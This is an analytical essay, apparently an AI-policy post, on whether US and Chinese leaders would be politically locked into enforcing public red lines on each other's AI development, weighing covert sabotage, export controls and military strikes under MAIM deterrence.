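If Xi set a public limit on American AI, ordinary Chinese people would learn of a violation mainly when the party's own media chose to report it. He could avoid most public anger by not publicizing the violation or by describing the American model as unimpressive. Experiments in China suggest that citizens disapprove of empty threats, but they have to notice that a threat was empty before they can disapprove of it.

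Senior officials would be harder to mislead, since they can read intelligence reports, but they might not agree that the crossing mattered. Delaney observes that influential people in China appear more likely than those in America to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. CNAS similarly says that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal for the Chinese AI community that it is for Silicon Valley. An official who doubts that American AI is dangerous has little reason to punish Xi for tolerating it.

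Fear of AI among the wider Chinese public also seems limited. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. People who like AI might still resent American superiority in it, and a government campaign could encourage that resentment. But such a campaign would be a deliberate choice, and a leader who wanted to keep his freedom of action would avoid it.

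American officials would also have to believe the threat. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so officials might take a new one for a bluff. The commerce ministry's promise of "all necessary measures" against "substantive harm" is vague about the trigger and the response. If Xi wanted to respond without force, he could restrict exports of rare-earth minerals, as China did in 2025, and present this as the consequence he had promised.

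### Sabotage that voters cannot see

Covert sabotage is the MAIM response most attractive to a leader who fears war. AI training runs can go wrong by chance, even when nobody interferes. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts this as an advantage, because a rival may not realize that a disappointing model was caused by an attack. But voters will not realize it either, and an audience cost can push a leader toward enforcement only if voters can tell enforcement from inaction.

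An invented example shows how much of the pressure to enforce a limit disappears when enforcement is secret. Suppose a president has publicly forbidden a Chinese model, and voters think it equally likely that the president has secretly sabotaged it or done nothing. The model is late in 80% of cases if it is sabotaged and in 40% if it is not. When the model is late, voters should raise their estimate of sabotage from 50% to 67%. When it is on time, they should lower it to 25%.

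Suppose the audience cost is 9 if voters are certain that the president did nothing, and proportionally less if they are unsure. The cost is then 3 if the model is late and 6.75 if it is on time. It averages 3.75 for a president who sabotages the model and 5.25 for one who does nothing. Sabotage therefore reduces the cost by only 1.5, whereas an open attack would remove the full 9. The reduction is small because voters who are unsure what happened still partly punish a president who sabotaged the model, and give some credit to one who did nothing.

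The president could tell voters about the sabotage, but this would let China's leaders look for the damage and might oblige them to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a public admission would carry serious risk for both sides. Hinting at the sabotage would avoid some of this danger, but it would be weak evidence that the sabotage had happened, since a president who had done nothing could hint just as easily.

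Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, because a state will hesitate to start a project it expects someone to wreck. This is a good reply to the objection that secret sabotage cannot deter, but it does not show that a leader would face audience costs, which arise only if people at home connect the damage with their own leader.

Sabotage may also fail to keep the rival below the line. MIRI doubts that it could do more than slow a project, because developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model. It notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In exercises simulating a race to superintelligence, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret and both kept advancing, but more slowly, though MIRI acknowledges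 that the sample is small. A president might therefore secretly sabotage a Chinese project for years and still appear to have ignored his own red line when China crossed it.

### When a leader could be locked in

The underlying progress in AI may be smooth, but the public sees it in jumps because companies release a new model every few months. DeepSeek's R1 shocked both financial markets and officials. Less than two weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cabinet member was publicly talking about sanctions. A release that plainly did something a president had forbidden would be hard to explain away.

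A public incident would be even harder for a president to ignore. Suppose a president had warned China against building AI that could attack the power grid, and a Chinese system then blacked out several American cities. The violation would be clear without an estimate of the system's training compute, and critics could replay the warning if the president didn't respond.

Critics of a retreat would have a receptive audience. Writing in AI Frontiers, Arnold describes opposition to Chinese dominance in AI as a rare point of agreement between Democrats and Republicans. An opposition party that had called for toughness could accuse the president of both weakness and dishonesty. Hawkish citizens tend to punish a retreat heavily, and an attack on American cities would make more citizens hawkish.

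Even then, most presidents would look for something less dangerous than a missile strike on a data center. A strike might not accomplish much. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Suppose a strike has a benefit of 15 and a cost of 40, for a net loss of 25, and the audience cost of doing nothing is 30. The president prefers the strike to doing nothing if the public is more than 83% likely to recognize that the red line was crossed, as it might well be after a blackout.

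But the president could still impose export controls. If they bring a benefit of 2 and cost 5, the net loss is 3, plus whatever part of the audience cost remains. With a 90% chance of recognition, the expected audience cost is 27. If the controls removed a fifth of that, the president's total loss would be 24.6, which is slightly better than the result of a strike. A president is therefore locked into a strike only if voters would accept almost nothing less.

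Voters could reach that point in two ways. The president might have named the strike in advance, which leaders rarely do, or might have used up the lesser responses on earlier crossings, so that another round of export controls would look like an excuse. MAIM's ladder makes the second more likely, since a state that climbs it one rung at a time has fewer mild responses left at each stage. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make the ladder clear so that nobody misreads an attack, but if voters understood it too, they would know exactly which step came next.

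Intelligence mistakes are more dangerous when the public is frightened. If intelligence agencies wrongly report that China has crossed the line and the report leaks, a president who asks for time to check it will look evasive. Obama could demand better evidence from Syria in 2013 because few Americans wanted a war, but a president facing a frightened public might not have weeks to wait for it.

The other country's leader has an audience too. A public American limit would make it humiliating for China to slow down, and China's commerce ministry has already called milder pressure "AI hegemonism". An American president would face the same problem under a Chinese threat, and Wildeford and Delaney think that opponents could portray negotiating as giving in to blackmail. If both leaders had promised not to give way, each might keep going because stopping had become politically impossible. Delaney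 suggests that one of them could still slow down by attributing the decision to the country's own safety concerns.

The risk of war also depends on how much the two countries think is at stake. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios in which a state might go to war over AGI. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to stop a rival from gaining one. No state has yet faced this situation, so their judgment deserves less confidence than a finding from past wars. If they are right, the most dangerous red line would be one that a leading country drew to keep a rival from catching up, as the United States would be doing if it built AGI first and then forbade China to build it.

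Burdette and Demelash studied shifts in power rather than broken promises, so a public commitment would add to whatever risk they identified. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this research in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma in whether to tell policymakers how much AI could change the world. A president who wanted a red line to bind would face the same dilemma in public. To make voters care about a technical limit, the president would have to convince them that a rival's AI could threaten the country's survival, but the rival would learn from the same speech how much it could gain by crossing the line.
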